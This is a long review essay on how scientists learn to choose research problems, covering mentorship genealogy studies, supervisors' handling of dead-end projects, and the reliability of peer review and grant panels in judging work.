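Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, examined 95,502 people who earned doctorates between 1945 and 2000 in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. They measured success by the number of students each person later supervised. Each additional supervisor a person had reduced the odds of never supervising a student by about 28%. Among people in a position to supervise, each additional one raised the expected number of students by about 29%.

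For the 9,296 people with two supervisors, Wuestman and colleagues also measured how far apart the supervisors were in the academic family tree. People whose supervisors had no common academic ancestor had 13.5% higher odds of having no students of their own than people for whom one supervisor had taught the other. Among those who could supervise at all, the expected number of students was 7.4% higher. Wuestman and colleagues call having such distant supervisors a high-risk, high-gain strategy, because ideas from unrelated fields often fail to combine.

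The two studies disagree about whether having dissimilar mentors helps or hurts a student's chances of surviving in academia. They may be measuring different things, since a family tree shows who taught whom, and two people from separate lineages can work on nearly the same problem. Liénard and colleagues looked at the content of the papers and at whether the trainee had combined the two fields. When they added family-tree distance to their model, it predicted little. The effects in mathematics are also small, given that the comparison is between the closest and most distant pairs possible.

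Neither study shows that an additional mentor improves anyone. Wuestman and colleagues admit that skilled students may be more likely to have several supervisors, though they think this bias is small because they accounted for the supervisors' success. The number of students a person trains is also a rough measure of how well that person chooses problems, because scientists in a dull field with plenty of jobs would train many students too.

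### Starting near the mentor and moving away

In an older study cited by Ma and colleagues, 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named as their most successful protégés people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. But in Ma and colleagues' own regressions, protégés were more likely to win prizes the more their topics differed from the mentor's and the smaller the share of their papers they had written with the mentor. According to the article's text, going from no papers with the mentor to all of them lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which cuts the odds to about a fifth. The coefficient in the published table implies an even steeper fall.

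Total separation doesn't seem to be best either. Xing, Sun and colleagues analysed about half a million pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics in *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024). For each pair, they built a network of all the papers either person had written, linking two papers if a later one cited both. They counted each dense cluster of at least ten papers as a topic. They called a topic primary if the mentor had published in it more than in the mentor's median topic, secondary if the mentor had published in it less, and new if only the student had published in it.

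The study measured how far a student had moved from the mentor's work by counting the citation links on the shortest path between each of the student's papers and each of the mentor's, then averaging over all the pairs. In all three fields, citations over the student's career rose with this distance up to a point and then fell. A second measure, which compared titles and abstracts instead of citation links, showed the same rise and fall.

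The students in the top fifth by citations usually mixed shared topics with new ones. They were more likely than students in general to have a large share of new topics, but less likely to have a share above 70 to 80%. Students who eventually overtook their mentors had often started in a secondary topic, one the mentor knew about but had not made a career of, and moved on to new topics earlier than other students. Xing and colleagues give the example of the Italian anatomist Giuseppe Levi, who trained the future Nobel laureates Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini, all of whom went into different fields.

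Secondary topics look somewhat better in this study than they should, because a primary topic is by definition one where the mentor published a lot, so the mentor is harder to surpass there whatever the topic's merits. This affects the comparison between the students who had more impact than their mentor only in secondary topics (about 37% in chemistry) and those who did so only in primary topics (only about 1%). The curved relationship between distance and citations does not depend on how primary topics are defined.

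The analysis also included only researchers with careers of more than thirty years. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot count people who tried to become independent early and then left academia. If moving far from the mentor's work is risky, the sample includes those who succeeded and omits many who failed. Moving too far could therefore be more harmful than the falling part of the curve suggests.

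That helps reconcile these results with those of Liénard and colleagues, who found that trainees whose early papers resembled their mentors' work were more likely to stay in academia. Liénard and colleagues measured resemblance before the end of the postdoc and looked at who got a position, while Ma and colleagues and Xing and colleagues measured it over whole careers and looked at who won prizes or citations. A student can gain from staying close to the mentor's work while learning and looking for a job, and from moving away from it later. The right distance probably changes with career stage, as Alon thought the balance between feasibility and interest does.

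It's less clear that moving away causes the success. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, sorted 3,401 computer scientists by how quickly they stopped publishing with their doctoral advisor. Five years after graduation, those who had stopped almost at once averaged 2,311 citations, those who tapered off over about five years averaged 1,924, and those who carried on averaged 1,622. But the first group already differed during the doctorate, when they wrote only 49% of their papers with the advisor, compared with 61% and 69% in the other groups. Independence may have helped them, or people with ideas of their own may both leave early and write better papers.

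How people assign credit may also explain some of the difference. Rosenfeld began the study after his department chair reprimanded him for publishing several more papers with his old advisor, which the chair said could hurt his career. Ma and colleagues likewise suggest that frequent joint papers can make a protégé seem to lack independence. If prize committees think the same way, protégés who keep working with their mentors will win fewer prizes even when their problems are excellent.

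### Judgment, topics, standing or connections

Of the four things a mentor might pass on, topics are the easiest to trace and probably the least important to keep. Students begin with their mentor's topics, and the mentor's secondary topics seem to make good starting points. But protégés generally do better when they move away from the topic they inherited, at least up to a moderate distance, which suggests that the topic itself doesn't explain their success. An AI agent given one researcher's taste would be like a student who never leaves the mentor's topics.

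Ma and colleagues see this as evidence that protégés learn judgment from their mentors. They think a protégé who succeeds on topics the mentor never studied has probably learned something general, such as how to recognise a promising question and present the answer well. The slow start of these protégés is also consistent with this explanation. Their mentors were not yet more famous than the matched mentors, so reputation could hardly have been helping the protégés, and whatever the protégés had learned had not yet shown up in their citations.

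But a protégé who changes topic still keeps the mentor's name and friends, and the same regressions suggest that these help. Having a mentor in the National Academy of Sciences roughly doubled a protégé's odds of election to it (a coefficient of 0.757, or an odds ratio of 2.1), compared with an odds ratio of 1.4 for having a mentor who would later win a prize. Existing members elect new ones, so at least part of this advantage could come from knowing the voters. The order is reversed for a protégé's odds of winning a prize, with ratios of 2.1 for a future prizewinner as mentor and about 1.5 for an Academy member.

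Other studies also provide evidence that connections matter. Xing and colleagues found that students who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact in all three fields, although those who wrote too many papers with the mentor had less. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger returned to the dismissals in Germany and found that the quality of the local department, which was so important for doctoral students, made no difference to how much professors produced. The quality of their coauthors, who could be anywhere, had a strong effect. He concludes that a department matters most to people who don't yet belong to a network outside it.

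Judgment could also explain that result, since professors have presumably already learned what they will from good colleagues, while students have not. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by counting only the successes that protégés achieved before their mentor became famous, or by having strangers rate the protégés' choice of topics without knowing who had trained them, but none of these studies did either.

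Mentors therefore very probably make a lasting difference to their students, and part of that difference could well be better judgment about which problems to choose. Students seem to learn much of their technique from postdocs and older students, and to get a place to start and contacts from the mentor. The expulsion of professors in Germany provides the strongest evidence that losing a good mentor does harm, but there is no record of what those professors would have told their students to work on.

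## How do supervisors and lab groups keep students out of dead ends?

Supervisors can often recognise a dead end sooner than their students because they have seen many more projects. A dead end is a line of work that won't give a useful result however well it is done. To a student, it can look like a good project going through a bad few months. A supervisor can refuse an idea before the student starts on it, narrow a problem that is too large, help work out why an experiment failed, set a point for giving up, and offer something else to work on. Researchers who spent time in laboratories have described parts of this in detail, but they did not count how many dead ends it prevented.

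### Refusing the first idea

Alon thinks taking the first problem that comes to mind is a common mistake, because a project that looks as if it will take months typically takes years. He therefore has newcomers spend three months reading, discussing and planning before they start research, and the lab celebrates when they do start. He also wants mentors to listen to students. They might ask what students like inside and outside science, what made them become scientists and whose work they admire, and then look for a project that fits the answers. Alon trusts ideas that have kept coming back for months or years more than ideas from the past few days.

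Three months is 5% of a five-year doctorate, so the rule would make up for the time it takes if it saved one student in four from losing a year. Alon claims a larger benefit, that each week spent choosing can save months or years, but he gives no figures. He also admits that not everyone is free to choose a problem or has time for a long search, especially when money is short and grant deadlines are close. Labs under these pressures may therefore find the rule hardest to follow, even though a dead end would hurt them most.

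Reading and planning also have limits. The AI researcher Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021, which he describes as a rough note), warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any work in the area. He recommends helping with someone else's project first, because the newcomer learns how the work goes without committing to it. This is compatible with Alon's rule as long as the newcomer can leave the project after the three months.

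### Cutting a problem to size

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how cancer researchers turn a large question into what she calls a "doable" problem. She introduced the idea in a 1987 article and developed it in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988). Until 1986, she interviewed scientists, technicians, students, administrators and funders, observed university and company laboratories, and sat in on courses in tumour biology. To run an experiment, a scientist has to bring together money, laboratory space, staff, skills, techniques, materials and an audience for the results. A student may have thought carefully about the biology but very little about the rest. Making the problem doable then means changing the question until it fits what the lab has or can get.

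Funders also influence the size of the problems labs choose. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders reject applicants who tell them not to expect progress in five years. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many labs solved this problem by adopting a standard package that combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes, with new techniques for cutting and recombining DNA. The package reduced trial and error, so a lab could expect results within a grant period.

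Fischbach and his mentor, the late Christopher Walsh, developed a more general method for their Stanford course, which Fischbach described in a 2024 paper in *Cell*, *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering*. He advises researchers to fix some parameters of a project and let the others float. Stanford News gives the example of someone interested in both artificial intelligence and climate change, who might assume that the project has to combine them even though AI may be the wrong tool for the climate question they care about. They can look for a better tool if they fix only the question, but if they also fix the method, they have to hope that a good problem exists where the two overlap.

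Fischbach also recommends an early go/no-go experiment, one whose result decides whether the project continues. He thinks other people should help plan the project, since they may notice traps that the person choosing it has missed. He expects every project to change seriously, so he has researchers regularly stop their daily work to ask whether the plan still makes sense.

### A failed technique or a false hypothesis

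A go/no-go experiment only helps if the lab can interpret a failure. In *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001), the sociologists Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson described how doctoral students have to learn that experiments often fail and that published papers hide this. Students who don't know this may abandon a good idea after one bad result, but they may also learn to excuse failures too readily and blame the equipment for years. The lesson probably varies between fields. *Rhythms of work*, a study of sixteen doctoral students in the sciences, found that their working practices differed, and it cites critics who think writers such as Delamont and Atkinson make scientific doctorates sound too much alike.

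The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology labs at a large American university to see how scientists reason during unfinished work. *How scientists think* reports that the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed, so Dunbar relied mainly on recordings of weekly lab meetings. At these meetings, one member presented recent results, and the others asked questions and suggested explanations or experiments. Dunbar interviewed the presenters beforehand about their hypotheses and next steps, and again afterwards to find out whether the meeting had changed them.

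In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings from three labs that Dunbar had studied. Of 417 experimental results, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of these (a wrong incubation temperature, for example) and proposed a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the 223 by repeating the experiment, changing the method, or running similar controls in other experiments. The surprising result came back 84 times, and the scientists then explained 51 of these theoretically and 33 by problems with the method.

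Of the 154 surprises, 70 (45%) did not recur. A student who dropped a hypothesis at the first contradictory result would often be reacting to an accident. But the scientists' first suspicion was also wrong fairly often by their own later judgment, since they eventually gave a theoretical explanation for a third of the surprises they followed up. Nobody checked whether these explanations were right, and 69 surprises got no follow-up.

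Dunbar gives a rather different impression in his earlier chapter, where he reports that scientists made little attempt to explain away unexpected findings. That count came from four meetings of one immunology lab, while the three labs in the later study worked on bacteria, parasites and viruses, so the labs may have differed. The two results are also easier to reconcile if scientists can blame the method and still take the finding seriously, as when they suspect the incubation temperature and run the experiment again.

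At the immunology meetings, colleagues discussed unexpected findings much more than expected ones. Of 40 findings for which the scientists had made a prediction, 18 were unexpected. Those 18 led to 176 exchanges with the rest of the group, or about ten each, compared with 23 exchanges for the 22 expected findings. Colleagues also corrected presenters' conclusions. At one meeting of an HIV lab, a postdoc drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings, and the others narrowed, widened, replaced or threw out seven of those conclusions.

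Some of these discussions turned an apparent failure into a better question. A postdoc in the immunology lab had expected immune cells that cause disease in the heart to go to the heart, and those that cause disease in the joints to go there. He found both kinds in both places. The head of the lab asked what the two kinds had in common that let them into the heart, and the group eventually proposed that separate mechanisms control how the cells enter an organ and how they start the disease. One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the postdoc how the discovery had come about. He never recalled that the others had shared in the reasoning. People can evidently forget that colleagues corrected them, so scientists' accounts of how they learned to judge problems may leave out much of what their lab contributed.

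The labs tended to ignore a surprise if it came early in a project and contradicted only an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption the scientist had made to get the experiment to work. Such a surprise could be the first sign that a project isn't feasible. Dunbar chose labs with outstanding reputations and had no ordinary labs to compare them with, so he can't show that their meetings made them successful. Only five of the 19 scientists below lab head in his main analysis were graduate students, and 12 were postdocs.

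### Setting a stopping point

At some point, repeating an experiment again takes more effort than the likely result is worth. Olah describes people who start on a problem more by circumstance than by choice and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that they set aside a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives and ask which one they would choose if they were starting over.

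A made-up example shows how much a supervisor's judgment could help. Suppose a student has five years, each project takes a year, and 25% of projects succeed. A student who runs all five projects to the end will have 1.25 successes on average and about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of having none.

Now suppose a supervisor reviews each project after three months, stops 80% of those that would fail, and mistakenly stops 10% of those that would succeed. Of every 100 projects, 75 would fail, and the supervisor stops 60 of them. The other 25 would succeed, and the supervisor stops 2.5 of them on average. That leaves 37.5 projects, of which 22.5 succeed, so the success rate among continued projects rises from 25% to 60%. The average project now takes

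0.375 × 12 + 0.625 × 3 ≈ 6.4 months.

The table gives the averages over five years, counting only projects that the student starts with at least a year left. The last column is for a worse supervisor, who stops the same share of failures but also half of the good projects.

| | No early stopping | Stops 10% of good projects | Stops 50% of good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 5 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
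| Projects run to the end | 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Successes | 1.25 | 1.91 | 1.23 |
| Chance of no success | 24% | 7% | 22% |

The better supervisor raises the number of successes by about half and makes the student much less likely to finish with nothing. Even the worse one does hardly any harm by this measure, because a stopped project takes three months, while a failed one takes a year. When new projects are easy to find, a supervisor can make quite a few mistakes and still be useful.

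But the example treats every success as equally valuable. Running every project to the end would be better if the 10% of good projects that the better supervisor stops are the unusual ones, and each is worth more than about six ordinary successes. The example also assumes that three months is enough to recognise most failures. The Glasgow physicists who took months to reproduce Moscow's sapphire measurements might well have failed a three-month review.

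The student also sees the outcomes of fewer projects, about three instead of five. For the others, the student learns what the supervisor expected but never whether the supervisor was right. Stopping projects early can therefore produce a better thesis but give the student less evidence for developing independent judgment.

Students may often stop projects themselves. *Supervisors' perspective on medical thesis projects and dropout rates* surveyed thesis supervisors at a large German university hospital, who reported 208 discontinued projects, 150 ended by the candidates and 58 by the supervisors.

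The survey also compared the supervisors' explanations with those candidates gave in an earlier survey. About 30% of candidates blamed the methods and 24% blamed the topic, compared with 8% and 6% of supervisors. Supervisors more often cited personal reasons (38%) or timelines (37%). The two groups may have been describing different projects, and each has a motive to blame something other than itself. But a supervisor who blames a project's failure on the student's private life has no reason to choose a different kind of project for the next student.

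Supervisors also need to see the student often enough to notice trouble. *What Took Them So Long?*, an interview study of delayed doctorates, presents its findings as a recipe for making a doctorate fail. The recipe includes a single overloaded supervisor who meets the student at most once every two or three months and lets the student decide whether and when anyone monitors progress. On that schedule, the three-month review in the example might be only their second meeting.

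### Offering another project

Stopping a project does little good if the student has nothing else to work on. *Exploring Reasons That U.S. MD-PhD Students Enter and Leave Their Dual-Degree Programs* describes Gerald (a pseudonym), a student whose animal model lost the traits he was studying after several generations of breeding. Nobody else was using the model. His programme advised him to start a new project, but he had only two weeks to write a detailed proposal, and his adviser didn't have the time or energy to get the project going. Gerald left in his sixth year, four years into the research part of the degree.

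A lab can prepare for this by giving each person more than one project. *How real science labs work* (2014), a blog post summarising an earlier chapter by Dunbar, reports his advice that scientists combine high-risk and low-risk projects so that each scientist is more likely to get some tangible result. All four of the lab heads he studied ran both risky and safe experiments. Dunbar also recommended overlapping projects within a lab. If Gerald had shared his animal model with a colleague, the colleague might have noticed the problem sooner or had related work that Gerald could join.

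The replacement can also come out of the failing project. Alon describes a stage he calls "the cloud", when experiments stop working and all the student's assumptions seem wrong. The student, who set out from question A towards answer B, may then notice a new problem, C, in the material at hand. Alon recommends switching if C is both more interesting and more feasible than B, and he thinks the mentor's task is to support the student until C appears. This advice can conflict with a fixed stopping point, because a supervisor who ends every project at the first long run of failures might end some just before the student finds something better. A reasonable compromise would be to stop pursuing B on schedule but allow a few weeks to look through the results so far.

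### Practising with faster feedback

All of this help relies on someone else's judgment, and students eventually need their own. Olah's exercises are meant to give feedback much faster than real projects do, though of lower quality. In one, a student lists research ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they still disagree about after some reflection. Guessing the ratings beforehand would probably make the exercise more useful, because a wrong guess shows the student where the mentor knows or considers something the student doesn't.

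A mentor could rate more ideas in an afternoon than most scientists can test in a career, but the ratings measure agreement with the mentor. A student could get very good at predicting the ratings without getting better at predicting which ideas will work. Some of Olah's other exercises reduce this risk by exposing the student to more opinions. He suggests interviewing other researchers about how they choose their problems, reading the history of science, and trying to state the strongest case for a rival school's taste.

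Olah thinks exercises like these helped him and occasionally helped people he mentored, but he says he is hardly an expert. The only evidence for the exercises, as for Alon's rule and Fischbach's course, is the experience of the people who recommend them. The exercises would be the easiest of the three to test. A department could ask half of its new students to do them for a year, then have all the new students forecast the results of projects already under way in other labs.

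### When the supervisor is wrong

A supervisor who prevents dead ends will also close off some good lines of work. In a comment quoted in *Research Taste Exercises*, the researcher Christian Szegedy thinks most of his errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advises graduate students not to listen to their advisors at all, because a doctorate is their one chance to fail as often as they need to, though he adds that this advice could also justify ignoring his own.

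Olah partly agrees with Szegedy but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be asked for advice. He suspects that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive. In the example above, almost a quarter of Gorbunov's students would finish five years without a success if they ran every project to the end.

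Supervisors can also steer students towards their own interests, sometimes without intending to. Olah has talked to doctoral students who reshape their ideas to make them acceptable to an advisor with different interests. He thinks the resulting projects are compromises that suit nobody very well and give the student little practice at judging problems. He advises such students to move to a group with closer interests, or to adopt the current group's interests for a while and exercise good taste within them. Alon traces a similar danger to the way papers present research, as a straight path from question to answer. A supervisor who expects real projects to go like that may come to see students mainly as a means to the answer.

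Some of these habits may pass from one generation of supervisors to the next. Lee (2008) cites sociological research that found supervisors' own experience as doctoral students strongly affects how they supervise. Someone whose advisor allowed no detours may allow none either, or may be determined to do the opposite, and either choice depends little on what the student's project needs.

Advice that is sensible for each student can also create a fashion. If a standard package makes problems doable, a careful supervisor will often recommend it, and so will the supervisor in the next lab. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of the increase may come from how projects were labelled, because the agency only introduced the category in 1983. But Fujimura concluded that by 1984 researchers were joining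 mainly because so many others already had. Her evidence shows how a problem can be a safe choice for each student while drawing money and people away from other approaches to cancer, though it doesn't show that oncogenes were a bad topic.

Supervisors rarely learn that an idea they turned down was good, because the student goes on to do something else. As an exercise, Olah suggests noticing when other people try an idea you have had and comparing their results with what you expected. A lab head could do the same with a list of refused projects, checking every few years whether other labs had tried them. This would reveal some of the mistaken refusals, but it would make the refused ideas look somewhat better than they were, since labs that tried them and failed would mostly not have published.

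## How well does the scientific community tell good problems from bad ones?

A student whose supervisor turns down an idea can still take it to other scientists. Scientists judge one another's choice of problems when they ask questions at seminars, review grant proposals and papers, and decide which results to cite or build on. They are fairly good at identifying weak work but much worse at predicting which sound projects will matter most, and there is some evidence that they rate unusual projects lower.

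### When each judgment comes

| Judgment | When it usually comes | What it mainly assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar questions | During the work | Validity, sometimes feasibility |
| Grant panel | Before most of the work | Feasibility and expected importance |
| Referees | Months after the work ends | Validity, and importance as it looks at the time |
| Citations | A few years after publication | Attention from other authors |
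| Others building on the result | Years to decades later | Validity and importance |

The grant panel's judgment is the only formal one that comes before a scientist has spent much time on a problem, and a rejection can end the work. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that scientists drop between a third and a half of the research lines for which a funder has rejected their proposal. When they do, nobody may ever learn whether the panel was right.

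Referees take months, and a rejection means starting again at another journal. According to *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, manuscripts the journal rejected came out elsewhere an average of 8.8 months later than the ones it accepted. Citations to the accepted articles peaked in the third year after publication. A student who spends three years on a project and another year getting it published would therefore see citations peak about seven years after choosing the problem, probably after the doctorate is over.

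### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argued that scientists' reactions to one another's work coordinate research without anyone in charge. He imagined a group of people trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper gets a share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each works alone with a full set, the group will hardly do better than its best member. But if they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, every piece someone fits shows the others what they could try next. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment. He thought markets work in a similar way, except that buyers and sellers respond to prices while scientists respond to published results.

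Scientists who choose problems this way look for the step that they are best placed to take, given what others have just found. Polanyi thought the problem should be neither too easy nor too hard for the person, since either would waste some of their ability. To judge whether the step is worth taking, scientists rely mainly on the standards of their profession, which he grouped under three headings:

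- plausibility, in the light of what scientists currently believe;
- scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject;
- originality, or how much the result should surprise other scientists.

The first two encourage conformity and the third encourages dissent, and Polanyi thought science needs both. He also explained how common standards could exist when no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science. Most scientists can judge work in the fields next to their own, and these overlapping areas form chains that link even astronomy to medicine.

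Polanyi's example of plausibility is a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms hitting a metal wire passed on far more energy than anyone thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result or think it worth repeating, and he concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it. Such disbelief can be wrong, as it was when some Western physicists doubted Moscow's sapphire measurements for years. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work for a time, but he thought the risk was worth taking because journals would otherwise fill with the work of cranks.

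He went further and claimed that independent choices give science the most efficient organisation possible, so long as each scientist keeps making the best contribution they can. His argument depends heavily on that condition. A helper can see at once whether a piece of the puzzle fits, but a scientist may have to rely on referees who disagree. Ten helpers may also try to fill the same gap while nobody works on the other side of the puzzle.

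### Two committees and the same papers

The best evidence on how consistently referees judge papers comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs had two independent committees review about 10% of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that went through the whole process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other had accepted.

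The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Both committees accepted 99 papers, and neither accepted 580, including 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on the other 203, or 23.0% of the total. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, while a rejected paper would have had a 14.9% chance of being accepted.

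Many of these disagreements were over borderline papers. If a weak acceptance and a near miss count as agreement, the committees disagreed about only 16.0% of papers. But they also reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

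NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that it had, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change.

To find out why reviewers disagree, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general harshness or generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

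The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So once they removed differences in harshness, about half of the variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. The true share may be even larger. With these variances, the average scores of two committees of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75, since

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75,

but the actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee discuss their papers, which could make them look more like-minded than they were to begin with.

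Authors do not seem to be better judges. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the 2021 experiment, authors typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, almost three times the actual rate. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Since even the people who did the work disagree about its merits, we probably can't expect a committee to be perfectly consistent.

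### What citations can and can't show

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would agree very well if they accepted the papers with the longest reference lists. To test whether referees are right, researchers usually compare the referees' decisions with later citations, because citations are easy to count and reflect the choices of many readers.

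Citations are a poor measure of whether a problem was worth choosing. They miss uses outside academic papers, such as in industry or public policy. Authors cite papers they think are wrong as well as papers they build on, and a handy method may get more citations than a discovery. Fields differ in how much they cite, and citing habits change over time. Famous authors and journals attract readers whatever the quality of the work, and anyone who copies references from another paper adds to the count without judging the work cited. A model trained to predict citations would learn these faults too. Citations also don't show what the scientist could have found by working on something else. Still, a paper that nobody has cited after ten years has probably not been very useful to other scientists, and most of the tests below compare large groups of papers, where some of the random variation averages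 out.

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and found no relationship between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones.

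The scores of accepted papers don't vary much, which makes any relationship with citations harder to detect. But reviewers did no better than this at deciding which good papers are important, the decision that matters most to ambitious authors. Their separate ratings of potential impact had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations for accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other scientists may also find easier to use.

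### Papers that journals rejected

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014), the journals were *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*, and the submissions dated from 2003 and 2004. Of the 1,008 manuscripts, 808 were eventually published.

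The journals' judgments predicted citations. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later got fewer citations than those they sent to referees. Among both accepted and rejected manuscripts, those with lower referee scores also got fewer citations. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited articles, 12 of them without review.

The rejection of all 14 papers is weak evidence that the journals were prejudiced against exceptional work, because they rejected nearly everything. They published only 62 of the manuscripts, so if their decisions had nothing to do with later citations, they would still have rejected all 14 about a third of the time (0.923¹⁴ ≈ 0.33). Most manuscripts, good or bad, were desk-rejected, and editors may have turned down some of the 14 because they did not suit the journal's readers. Still, the result gives no sign that these journals could recognise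 exceptional papers.

Publication in a famous journal itself attracts citations, so comparing accepted with rejected papers can make referees look better than they are. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. On average, the rejected manuscripts got 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal, so prestige alone is unlikely to explain why rejected work gets fewer citations.

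Even a specialised journal can tell better manuscripts from worse ones to some extent. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that articles in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts the journal rejected that were published elsewhere averaged 13.7. But citations to the rejected manuscripts varied enormously, so an author could learn little about a paper from its rejection.

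### Grant scores and later output

Grant panels have a harder task than referees because they judge research that hasn't been done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile score and generally funds the best ones first until the money runs out. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that those with better scores tended to produce more papers, citations and patents. A score about ten points worse was associated with roughly 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar publication records, careers and institutions. The panels seem to have learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

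Fang, Bowen and Casadevall used the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* to ask whether the scores help panels with the decisions they face now. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, because the NIH rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in output. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

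The two analyses can be reconciled. In the top group, each extra point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant at the 15th percentile had about 96 fewer on average than one at the 5th, a large difference given that the median grant had around 128. But some grants produce thousands of citations and others none, and this variation is much larger than the difference between scores. A funder that makes thousands of awards can therefore gain from using the scores, while an applicant learns almost nothing from one score about how the project will turn out.

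Neither analysis can show how well panels reject bad proposals, because both cover only funded grants. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. They suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and let the agency choose among those by lottery or according to its priorities. A lottery would save time and stop applicants from reading too much into small differences in score. But it would also discard whatever panels know about the proposals at the very top, and grants with scores of 2 or better did receive significantly more citations than the rest.

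### A preference for the familiar

Random errors in judgment sometimes put bad projects ahead of good ones. A preference that scientists shared for certain kinds of project would be more serious, because they would learn to propose those kinds.

Boudreau and colleagues looked for such a preference by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals about endocrine disease and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators did not know who the applicants or the other evaluators were, and the applicants did not know who the evaluators were.

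Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of as much as 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and the most distant. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, this is good evidence that expertise itself makes people harsher. If evaluators were mainly helping their own field, one would expect the opposite. The researchers think that experts notice more flaws. If so, a higher score from someone in a distant field doesn't show that they saw more promise in the idea.

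Novelty had an effect of similar size. Scores rose with a little novelty and then fell for the most novel proposals. This evidence is weaker because researchers cannot randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues tried to adjust for other differences, but they did not track which projects succeeded and could not rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects on average. Whether or not the evaluators were right, scientists who see novel proposals score badly have a reason to make their next one less novel.

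Researchers also lean toward the familiar in the experiments they publish. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modelled knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover, and used millions of biomedical articles from thirty years to infer how scientists choose their next experiment. Scientists mostly made conservative choices, near molecules that were already prominent. This works well when a field is new, but in simulations, riskier choices and less repetition uncovered a mature network faster.

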